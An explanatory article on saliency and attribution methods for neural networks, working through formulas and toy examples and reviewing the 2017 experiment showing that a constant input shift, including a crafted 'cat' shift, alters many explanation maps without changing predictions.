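# Input invariance failures and the manipulability of saliency explanations

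## What is a saliency explanation, and how is it computed?

A saliency explanation scores each part of a machine-learning model's input, such as a pixel of a photograph, a word of a review, or a column of a patient's record. Each score represents how much that part mattered to a single prediction. With images, people usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture, hence the name saliency map. Attribution is another word for a saliency explanation.

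People want such maps because the most accurate classifiers are often neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a network labelled one photograph "cat". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the maps to locate objects, although their network had trained only on image labels and never on outlines or boxes. Allowed five guesses per image, the method missed on 46.4% of a public test set; the winning entry, which had more than image labels to learn from, missed on 29.9%. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, drew maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, so that a specialist could see which spots on the retina contributed to a grade. They also found a flaw in the architecture of a chemistry network after several atoms of one molecule received identical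 scores although their neighbours differed. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies heatmaps to tissue samples, with red for pixels that favour a class and blue for pixels that count against it, and *What is relevant in a text document?* does much the same for words.

A saliency map explains a model only if it reflects how the model makes its predictions. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) cast doubt on this by showing that adding a constant to the data can change a map while every prediction stays the same. Which maps change, and whether they should, depends on the formulas used to compute them.

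### Scores, logits and the softmax

A classifier takes an input $x$ with features $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. These raw scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

$$P_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each one by the same factor.

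A saliency explanation can target either a class's logit or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues used logits because the probability of "cat" can rise when only the score for "dog" has dropped. However, a feature that raises every logit equally still gets a saliency score, even though it has no effect on the probabilities. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) corrects this by subtracting from each last-layer weight the average of that feature's weights across classes. Below, $f(x)$ is the output being explained, usually the logit of the predicted class.

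### Gradients, with and without the input

The gradient of $f$ is the vector of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others are held fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole vector in one backward pass.

The idea of using the gradient as a saliency map comes from linear models. If $f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b$, the size of $w_i$ is a natural measure of feature $i$'s importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of the gradient and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel.

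A gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Take $f(x)=3x_1+0.5x_2$ at the point $(1,20)$. The gradient is $(3,\,0.5)$ and puts the first feature on top, yet 10 of the 13 points in the output come from the second. Gradient times input, the product

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

gives $(3,10)$. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature went to zero. So zero is already the point of comparison here, even though nobody has chosen it.

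Gradient maps of images tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative itself jumps about at very small scales. They followed one pixel's derivatives along a line so short that the images at its two ends look identical to a person, and found large swings. Their remedy is to average the maps of many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

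Here $M$ is the original map, $n$ is the number of copies and $\varepsilon_k$ is random Gaussian noise. The maps looked better with a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and changed little beyond about 50 copies. The authors had no measure of quality other than appearance, and they left open the possibility that the speckle accurately reflected the network's behavior. SmoothGrad can be applied to any gradient-based method, since $M$ can be any map.

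### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

The gradient with respect to a feature can be zero even when the model's output depends on that feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give the model's only feature a score of zero.

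Integrated Gradients gets round this by collecting gradients along the way. The user first picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing present". The method then walks in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradient over the walk, and multiplies by the distance that each feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

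In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the increase in the output. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of it.

The user must choose a baseline, and the choice affects the scores. For images they recommend a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros in place of the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network). They want a baseline that carries no signal and whose output is near zero; an image of pure noise would also qualify. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates the effect of the baseline with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Against the baseline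 $(0,0)$, each feature scores one half. Against $(1,0)$, the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, since they compare the same input with different baselines.

### Redistributing the output backwards through the layers

Another family of methods redistributes the output backward through the network, layer by layer, to the input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents the original version, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), as a conservation law. The output neuron starts with relevance $f(x)$, and the relevances in every layer must sum to $f(x)$. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

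Conservation alone leaves a great many ways to divide the total. The basic rule divides it in proportion to what each neuron sent forward. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, then

$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}}\,R_k$$

Suppose a neuron holds relevance 6 and its two inputs sent it 3 and −1, which makes 2 in total. They receive 9 and −3. An input that pulled against the total gets relevance of the opposite sign, and the sum is still 6. (A small extra term in the denominator keeps the fraction from exploding when the total is close to zero.)

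For a network with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, basic LRP equals gradient times input, provided the denominators include the biases. Shrikumar and colleagues wrote out the rule for two successive layers and noticed that the activation of the neuron between them appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the activation entering the first layer multiplied by the product of the weights, and that product is the gradient.

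Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a principle that would select the rule. They begin with a root point $\tilde x$, an input close to $x$ at which the output is zero. Their illustration is a photograph of a building with only the building blurred out. Expanding $f$ around that point gives each pixel the score

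$$R_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde x}(x_i-\tilde x_i)$$

For a whole network a good root is expensive to find, and the search may fail. Deep Taylor Decomposition makes a separate small expansion for every neuron instead, each with its own root point, and chains the results together from the output down. A neuron with inputs $x$, weights $w$ and relevance $R$ passes to input $i$ the amount

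$$\frac{w_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)}{\sum_h w_hx_h}\,R$$

The root point is thus a baseline for one neuron, and its choice determines the rule. A root at zero recovers LRP's proportional rule. The nearest root in any direction makes the shares proportional to the squared weights. When all inputs are positive, as they are after a ReLU, restricting the search for a root gives a rule that counts only the positive weights.

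PatternAttribution estimates the root point from data. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, motivate it with a toy problem. There is a quantity $y$ to recover and a disturbance $\epsilon$ that has nothing to do with it. The model receives $x_1=y+\epsilon$ and $x_2=\epsilon$, and the right answer is $x_1-x_2$, with weights $(1,-1)$. The second input contains no information about $y$, but its weight is as large as the first, because the model needs it to cancel the disturbance. The authors call the part of the input that varies with $y$ the signal and the rest the distractor. The direction of the signal, or pattern, is

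$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,y]}{\sigma_y^2},$$

the covariance of the inputs with the neuron's output, divided by the variance of that output. Taking the distractor as the root point, $\tilde x=x-a\,(w^{T}x)$, reduces the redistribution rule to $w_ia_iR$. In a network with ReLUs the pattern comes mainly from the examples on which the neuron is active, and the computation is ordinary backpropagation with each weight $w_i$ replaced by $w_ia_i$.

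On the toy problem, gradient times input gives $(y+\epsilon,\,-\epsilon)$, while PatternAttribution gives $(y,\,0)$. The zero for $x_2$ is debatable, because changing $x_2$ changes the model's output. PatternAttribution describes where the information is in the data as well as what the model computes, so its scores can depend on the data set even when the model is fixed.

### Shapley values and SHAP

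The last method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a prediction, the players are features. They join one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the score is

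$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is simply the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Most models cannot run with features missing, so $v(S)$ needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined it as the model's average output over the data, given the values of the features in $S$, and called the resulting scores SHAP values. With no features known, $v$ is the average prediction, called the base value. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the base value. Many implementations treat features as independent and fill in the missing ones with values drawn from the data. Baseline Shapley, discussed by Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*,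 instead takes the missing values from a single baseline input, as Integrated Gradients would. Exact computation needs $2^n$ values of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Larger problems require sampling or faster methods designed for a particular type of model.

On a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b$ all these methods shrink to one-line formulas, and the family resemblance becomes visible.

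| Method | Score of feature $i$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient, with or without SmoothGrad | $w_i$ |
| Gradient times input | $w_ix_i$ |
| LRP, proportional rule (bias in the denominator) | $w_ix_i$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $w_i(x_i-x_i')$ |
| PatternAttribution | $w_ia_i\,f(x)$ |
| SHAP, independent features | $w_i(x_i-\mathrm{E}[x_i])$ |

Gradient times input, LRP and SHAP differ from Integrated Gradients only in the baseline. The first two use zero, and SHAP uses the average of the data.

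### Axioms in place of right answers

Saliency maps are hard to evaluate because there is no known correct map to compare them with. As Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues point out, anyone who knew exactly how a network reached its decision would not need a saliency map. One can scramble the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the output drops, but it may drop only because the network never saw such distorted images in training. One can also check whether the high scores fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but the network sometimes relies on the background, and a good map should then show that. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no test they could think of could distinguish a bad map from a badly behaved model or a side effect of altering the data. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have whatever the correct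 map is.

One is completeness. The scores must add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=f(x)-f(x')$$

Completeness matters most when a model's numeric output is used directly, as when it sets insurance premiums. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Another is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks receive identical attributions if they give equal outputs on every input, however different they are inside. The reasoning is that training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on little more than the random starting point, and the credit a feature gets should not depend on that difference. Gradients satisfy this requirement because a function's derivative does not depend on how a network computes the function. Integrated Gradients also satisfies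 it because it uses only gradients and the baseline.

A map can satisfy these two axioms and still be uninformative. Montavon and colleagues mention a map that spreads the output evenly over all the pixels. If the map spreads the difference $f(x)-f(x')$ evenly instead, it is complete and implementation invariant but gives no information about any individual pixel. The 2017 list therefore also includes a score of zero for any feature that the function ignores, and linearity, which means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to show that only methods that integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input always satisfy these two conditions together with completeness and implementation invariance. Among single paths, only the straight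 line is guaranteed to treat interchangeable features alike.

Baseline Shapley averages over several paths, and its attributions can differ from those of Integrated Gradients. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that a preference for either is somewhat subjective. Axioms can rule out a method, but more than one method may satisfy them. Later work has added further axioms, including Sundararajan and Najmi's affine scale invariance, which concerns a feature's unit and zero point.

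### How alike are two maps?

Any claim that an explanation has changed needs a measure of change, and two are common. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only their order. Rank the features from highest to lowest in each map, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and, if there are no ties, compute

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

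The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order, and around 0 for unrelated orders. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features in one map that are also among the $k$ highest-scoring features in the other.

Rank correlation and top-k overlap can disagree. If one map ranks five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the rank correlation is 0.8, while the overlap is complete for $k=2$ and zero for $k=1$. In an image with tens of thousands of pixels, most of them background, rank correlation depends heavily on the order of unimportant pixels, and top-k overlap depends on the choice of $k$. Both measures also penalize a bright spot's shift by a single pixel as much as a jump across the picture, whereas a person comparing the heatmaps would consider the one-pixel shift a smaller change. The results also depend on whether one ranks the signed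 scores or their absolute values, since a strongly negative score comes last in the first ranking and near the top in the second.

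## What did the 2017 constant-shift experiment show?

Kindermans and colleagues built pairs of neural networks that make the same predictions about the same pictures and differ only in how the pictures are encoded as numbers. They computed a saliency map for each network and compared the two maps. A saliency method passes the test only if the maps are identical, so they needed no similarity measure.

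The test comes from a requirement that they named input invariance: a saliency method should "mirror the sensitivity of the model with respect to transformations of the input". If a change to the data makes no difference to the model's behaviour, it should make no difference to the explanation, and if the model does respond, the explanation should too. Their experiments cover only changes to which the model doesn't respond. For a constant shift $m$, and with $A(f,x)$ for the map that a method gives for model $f$ at input $x$, the condition is

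$$A(f_1,\,x)=A(f_2,\,x+m)$$

where $f_2$ is a copy of $f_1$ adjusted to the shifted data.

Kindermans and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 2 November 2017. They also submitted it to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. In December 2017, Kindermans gave a 15-minute talk on it in the session *Methods 2* (2017) at *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017), a workshop at NIPS, another leading conference. The workshop's organisers thought that the field still lacked theoretical foundations and proof of practical use. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2019) later published *Explainable AI*, a book that grew from the workshop and includes a chapter by Kindermans and colleagues (pages 267 to 280).

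### How a bias cancels the shift

Take an input $x_1$ to the first network and add a constant vector to it:

$$x_2=x_1+m$$

The vector $m$ can hold a different number for each pixel, but every picture in the data set gets the same vector. A neuron in the first layer of $f_1$ multiplies the inputs by its weights $w$, then adds a bias $b_1$, which is a constant learned in training:

$$z=w^{T}x_1+b_1$$

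If the same neuron received the shifted input, its value would be off by $w^{T}m$. The second network corrects for this by subtracting that amount from the bias of every first-layer neuron:

$$b_2=b_1-w^{T}m$$

Put the shifted input and the new bias together, and the two extra terms cancel:

$$w^{T}x_2+b_2=w^{T}x_1+w^{T}m+b_1-w^{T}m=z$$

Every first-layer neuron thus has exactly the same value in both networks, however large the shift. The later layers are identical, so the logits and probabilities are also the same. The gradients match too, because the second network computes $f_2(u)=f_1(u-m)$ for any input $u$, and subtracting a constant from the input doesn't change the slope at the corresponding point.

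For example, the network $f_1(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b)$ has two input features and no bias. For the input $(0.9,\,0.2)$, its output is $1.8+0.2=2.0$ and its gradient is $(2,1)$. Gradient times input therefore gives the scores $(1.8,\,0.2)$, so the first feature gets 90% of the credit.

Shifting both features by −1 changes the input to $(-0.1,\,-0.8)$ and the bias to $0-(2\cdot(-1)+1\cdot(-1))=3$. The output is still $-0.2-0.8+3=2.0$, and the gradient is still $(2,1)$. But gradient times input is now $(-0.2,\,-0.8)$, so both features appear to lower the output, the second four times as much as the first. The scores sum to −1.0 because the adjusted network outputs 3.0 when both features are zero and 2.0 for this input.

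The paper's abstract describes the shift as having no effect on the model, which is slightly imprecise. The two networks have the same weights but different first-layer biases, and they are different functions. For example, the second one outputs 5.0 when given the unshifted input $(0.9,\,0.2)$. They agree only when each receives the data in its own encoding. Implementation invariance concerns networks with equal outputs on every input, so it doesn't apply to this pair, and input invariance is a separate requirement.

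### The networks and the digits

Kindermans and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their first network has three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each, and they trained it for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) on pixel values between 0 for black and 1 for white. The first shift subtracts 1 from every pixel, so the second network receives values between −1 and 0. Both networks classify 98.3% of images correctly. The researchers note that better MNIST classifiers exist but that the gap makes no significant difference to their findings. This is right, because the cancellation does not depend on the network's accuracy.

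The text first describes a convolutional network and then, in the next sentence, a multi-layer perceptron, in which every first-layer neuron has its own weight for every pixel. The difference matters for the later experiments. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the picture and normally has one bias per filter. That bias can absorb a uniform shift, because the shift's contribution, $w^{T}m$, is the same at every position (except at the edges, if the network pads the picture with zeros). It generally can't absorb a shift that varies across the picture, because each position would need its own correction. A perceptron can absorb both kinds of shift, because each first-layer neuron takes the whole picture as input and has its own bias.

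The paper's evidence consists of heatmaps for a few digits, with no average over a test set and no rank correlation. This is less of a weakness than it sounds for judging whether a map changes at all, because for most of the methods that can be worked out from their formulas. The heatmaps add an impression of how large the change looks to a person.

### Which maps changed

The methods in the test fall into three groups. The first is the plain gradient. The second is signal methods, which try to isolate the pattern in the input that excites neurons higher up in the network. Guided Backprop runs backpropagation but discards negative values at every ReLU. PatternNet, which is related to PatternAttribution, replaces each weight in the backward pass with an entry of the learned pattern. Methods in the third group divide the output into contributions from the individual inputs, and Kindermans and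 colleagues reserve the word attribution for them. This group contains gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Deep Taylor Decomposition, and every failure in the paper comes from it.

After the uniform shift, the experiment used a second one, in which $m$ is a picture of a checkered box. This shift was tested only on the third group of methods, so the table's results for the other methods are derived from the formulas.

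| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered shift | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | No test; a pass follows from the formula | The gradient is the same in both networks |
| Guided Backprop, PatternNet | Pass | No test; a pass follows from the formula | The maps depend on weights or patterns and on which neurons are active |
| Gradient times input | Fail | Fail | The shifted input is a factor in the score |
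| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Fail | Fail | The input moves and the baseline stays |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Pass | Fail | The darkest pixel value follows a uniform shift but not a patterned one |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, root at zero (LRP) | Fail | Fail | The shifted input is a factor in the redistribution rule |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution root | Pass | Pass | A covariance ignores added constants |
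| SmoothGrad | Same as the method it wraps | No test; same as the method it wraps | It only averages that method's maps |

Gradient times input is the simplest failure to follow. Its score for feature $i$ changes by exactly

$$m_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

so with a uniform shift of −1 the second map is the first map minus the gradient. On MNIST this changes which parts of the picture can light up at all. In the original encoding the background is 0, so every background pixel scores zero whatever its gradient, and only the strokes of the digit can show. In the shifted encoding the value 0 belongs to pure white. The brightest parts of the strokes now score zero, and the background can appear in the map. The authors repeat a complaint from Smilkov and colleagues that multiplying by the input restricts the map, without justification, to pixels that are not zero.

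Integrated Gradients has the same problem when its baseline is a vector of zeros. Because $f_2(u)=f_1(u-m)$, a baseline $x'$ in the second network gives the same scores as the baseline $x'-m$ in the first. With a shift of −1, a zero baseline in the second network corresponds to a baseline of +1 in the first. The method therefore compares the digit with a black image in the first network and, in effect, a white image in the second. Researchers dispute whether the fault lies in the method or in leaving the baseline at zero.

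The black baseline avoids the problem as long as the shift is uniform. This baseline is an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data set, measured after the shift. That value is 0 in the original encoding and −1 in the shifted one, so the difference between the digit and the baseline stays the same.

They chose the checkered shift to break this arrangement. The lowest pixel value is a single number, so a picture filled with it is flat, but the checkered shift adds different amounts to different pixels. For the first network, the equivalent baseline is the flat picture minus the checkerboard. Each pixel's distance from the baseline includes the checkerboard's value at that pixel, so checkered boxes appear in the heatmap of a handwritten digit. The boxes appear with both baselines for Integrated Gradients, and with gradient times input and LRP.

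LRP's rule contains the product of weight and input, so its attributions change for the same reason as those of gradient times input. In the two-feature network, they change whether or not the rule includes the bias in the denominator. With the bias included, LRP gives $(-0.2,\,-0.8)$ after the uniform shift, the same as gradient times input. Kindermans and colleagues print the rule without the bias in the denominator, and that version gives $(0.4,\,1.6)$. These values do sum to the output of 2.0, but the first feature's share still falls from nine tenths to one fifth.

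PatternAttribution passed under every shift in the paper. Its score for feature $i$ is $w_ia_i$ times the output, and neither the weight nor the output changes. The remaining factor, the pattern $a$, comes from the covariance between the inputs and the neuron's output, which measures how they vary around their averages. Adding a constant to an input adds the same constant to its average, so the covariance stays the same:

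$$\mathrm{cov}[x+m,\,y]=\mathrm{cov}[x,\,y]$$

For neurons with a ReLU, the cancellation depends on which examples are averaged. The formula in the paper combines the average input over the examples on which the neuron is active with the average output over all examples. Taken literally, this would leave a remainder proportional to $m$ whenever the two groups have different average outputs. The remainder vanishes if both averages use only the active examples, and the PatternAttribution heatmaps show no difference between the networks. Six of the paper's eight authors had also worked on PatternAttribution, so the only attribution method that didn't fail was largely their own. Their involvement doesn't affect the validity of the covariance argument, but that argument covers only constant shifts.

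SmoothGrad averages a method's saliency maps over noisy copies of the input, so it can't fix a method that fails. If the method multiplies by the shifted input, every map contains the shift, and so does the average. SmoothGrad therefore failed when applied to gradient times input, LRP or zero-baseline Integrated Gradients. It passed when applied to plain gradients, the signal methods, PatternAttribution or black-baseline Integrated Gradients.

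Passing this test is also weaker evidence for a method than it might seem. Guided Backprop passes because the two networks have the same weights. Kindermans and colleagues point out that it could give different maps for two networks with different weights, even if their outputs agree on every input, so it violates implementation invariance. They mistakenly extend this remark to the plain gradient, which satisfies implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also satisfies implementation invariance, but it fails this test.

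### A cat in the explanation

The checkered shift leaves a recognisable trace in the heatmap. The researchers also wanted to show that someone could choose the explanation in advance, so they drew a cat by hand and looked for a constant shift that would make gradient times input produce a heatmap of the cat.

Finding the shift takes one line of algebra. Let $\hat s$ be the desired map and $\hat x$ the picture that is to receive it. After a shift by $m$, the map is the gradient multiplied, pixel by pixel, by $\hat x+m$. Setting this equal to $\hat s$ and solving for $m$ gives

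$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\partial f_1/\partial x}-\hat x,$$

where the division is also pixel by pixel and the gradient is the one at $\hat x$.

In the two-feature network, suppose someone wants the scores $(0.2,\,3.0)$ instead of $(1.8,\,0.2)$. Dividing the desired scores by the gradient $(2,1)$ gives $(0.1,\,3.0)$, and subtracting the input gives the shift $m=(-0.8,\,2.8)$. The new bias is $0-(2\cdot(-0.8)+2.8)=-1.2$, so the output is still $0.2+3.0-1.2=2.0$, while the scores are exactly the chosen ones. The scores don't have to add up to the output, because the bias makes up the difference.

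The same shift also changes Integrated Gradients, even though the formula was designed for gradient times input. The next table gives the scores, assuming that both features range from 0 to 1 in the original data and, for PatternAttribution, that they vary independently and by equal amounts. The output is 2.0 in every column.

| Method | Original encoding | Shift of $(-1,\,-1)$ | Shift of $(-0.8,\,2.8)$ |
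|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(2,\,1)$ | $(2,\,1)$ | $(2,\,1)$ |
| Gradient times input | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ | $(-0.2,\,-0.8)$ | $(0.2,\,3.0)$ |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ | $(-0.2,\,-0.8)$ | $(0.13,\,1.88)$ |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ | $(0.64,\,1.36)$ |
| PatternAttribution | $(1.6,\,0.4)$ | $(1.6,\,0.4)$ | $(1.6,\,0.4)$ |

The black baseline in the last column is $(-0.8,\,-0.8)$, since −0.8 is now the lowest value anywhere in the data. The second feature never falls below 2.8, so relative to this baseline it always appears strongly present and receives most of the credit.

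When the full formula is applied to real digits, the shifted picture $\hat x+m$ equals $\hat s$ divided by the gradient, so the digit cancels out of the second network's input. The formula also produces a very large shift where the gradient is close to zero. The authors therefore clipped every entry of $m$ to the range from −0.3 to 0.3, which keeps the digit visible. They write that without clipping, the map would show only the cat.

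Clipping allows only partial control over the scores. In the two-feature network, it reduces the shift to $(-0.3,\,0.3)$, and gradient times input then gives $(1.2,\,0.5)$, which lies between the original scores and the chosen ones. On MNIST, partial control was enough to make a cat visible in the explanation for a digit. This happened with gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with either baseline, but the PatternAttribution map stayed the same.

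To use this trick, a manipulator must control both the preparation of the data and the first layer of the model, because the shift applies to the whole data set and the network's biases have to change with it. Shifts of up to 0.3 are also clearly visible on pixels that span a range of 1. The cat experiment therefore differs from later attacks that alter a single picture very slightly and leave the network unchanged. The formula also fits $m$ to one picture. For any other digit, the term added to gradient times input is $m$ multiplied by that digit's own gradient, so the result may not look like the same cat.

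Still, the manipulator wouldn't have to harm the model. As long as the data and the network stay matched, accuracy remains 98.3% and checking the predictions couldn't reveal the change.

### What the authors claimed

Kindermans and colleagues concluded that many saliency methods attribute incorrectly when a constant shift is added to the data, that someone can exploit this to produce a deceptive explanation, and that input invariance is a prerequisite for reliable attribution. The first conclusion goes slightly further than the experiment supports. Getting two different maps for the same prediction shows that the method depends on the encoding, but not that either map is wrong, unless one already accepts that the encoding should make no difference. In the two-feature network, $(1.8,\,0.2)$ correctly accounts for how the output differs from the output at $(0,0)$, and $(-0.2,\,-0.8)$ correctly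 accounts for how it differs from the output at $(1,1)$, with both points in the original units. A user who sees only one of the heatmaps, without the baseline, can't tell which comparison it shows.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" also illustrates this difficulty with baselines on larger pictures, without any shift. It uses VGG16, a convolutional network, and photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For both Integrated Gradients and Deep Taylor Decomposition, maps drawn with two different baselines visibly differed. The paper accepts that a sensible baseline depends on the field and the task, and warns that people can unintentionally misrepresent a model if they don't understand what their baseline implies.

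They also noted that normalising the data before computing the explanation would remedy the shifts in their own experiments. Subtracting each feature's average over the data set removes a constant shift, because the shift raises the average by the same amount as the feature itself. This works for the checkerboard and the cat as well as for the uniform shift. But it also involves a choice about what zero means. Suppose both features in the example average 0.5. After normalisation the input is $(0.4,\,-0.3)$, and gradient times input gives $(0.8,\,-0.3)$ whichever encoding the data started in. The scores are now stable, but they differ from both earlier sets because zero now means the average input.

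Kindermans and colleagues didn't regard normalisation as a general solution, because it wouldn't protect against other transformations. They stated that their work covers only one kind of transformation, the constant shift, and proves only that at least one harmless change can disrupt many methods. They left it as an urgent research question which methods and reference points would remain reliable under all possible transformations.

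The authors worried more about data that people can't inspect by eye. Anyone who sees a cat in the explanation of a handwritten digit will know something is wrong. With a model of speech or text, there may be no such warning, and they could not say how anyone would catch the same manipulation, or an honest mistake with the same effect.

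## Are the methods at fault, or was the baseline left behind?

The main objection to the 2017 experiment is that it shifted the data and adjusted the network but kept the baseline at zero. Zero stood for black in the first encoding and white in the second, so Integrated Gradients made two different comparisons, which should give different scores.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as part of the method. Kindermans and colleagues' condition, $A(f_1,x)=A(f_2,x+m)$, has no separate term for the baseline, so the user's choice of baseline is treated as part of $A$. A rival condition treats the baseline as separate from the method and transforms it together with the data. That condition comes from economics and predates the 2017 experiment.

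### Zero points and units

Cost sharing is the study of how to split a joint bill among people who asked for different amounts. One of its conditions is scale invariance, which requires that everyone's share stay the same if one person's demand is recorded in kilograms instead of tonnes. The zero point is not a problem in cost sharing, because a demand of zero means the person asked for nothing.

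*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) applies the same mathematics to changes in a quantity, such as a firm's spending from one quarter to the next. In its main example, the firm buys a part abroad, so its spending is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, and spending rises by 86. Multiplying each variable's change by the partial derivative at the new values gives contributions that add up to 130.5 instead of 86. Integrating the derivatives along a straight line from the old values to the new ones gives about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, which add up to 86. Economists call this the Aumann-Shapley method, and Integrated Gradients is the same method applied to a neural network.

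In this setting the starting point is last quarter's figures, and zero has no special role. Some variables have no natural zero at all. Sun and Sundararajan mention temperature, and also the Reynolds number, which describes how a fluid flows. They therefore used a stronger condition, affine scale invariance. Convert feature $i$ to a new scale with $u_i=c\,x_i+d$, where $c$ changes the unit and $d$ the zero point, and leave the other features alone. Let $g$ be the model rewritten for the new scale, so that $g(u)=f(x)$. The condition is that every feature $j$ keeps its score:

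$$A_j(x,\,x',\,f)=A_j(u,\,u',\,g)$$

Here $u'$ is the old baseline $x'$ after the same conversion.

A model predicts ice-cream sales as $f=2T+30w$, where $T$ is the temperature in Celsius and $w$ is 1 at weekends and 0 otherwise. On a Saturday at 10 °C, the output is 50. With a weekday at 0 °C as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 20 to the temperature and 30 to the weekend. In Fahrenheit, the same day is at 50 degrees, and the model becomes $\tfrac{10}{9}(T_F-32)+30w$. If the baseline temperature stays at zero, the temperature's score rises to 55.6, above the weekend's 30. That score is correct for a comparison with a day at 0 °F, which is about −18 °C. Converting the baseline to 32 °F brings the score back to 20.

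Sun and Sundararajan also considered a shortcut that attributes the new and old values separately against a fixed baseline of zero, then subtracts the old attributions from the new. They found that it violates affine scale invariance. For example, let $f=x_1x_2$, and let the input move from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so that only the second variable changes. The shortcut gives each variable half the credit. If the first variable's zero point is shifted so that its value of 1 is recorded as 2, the shortcut gives all the credit to the first variable, even though it never changed. A straight path from the old input to the new one gives all the credit to the second variable on either scale.

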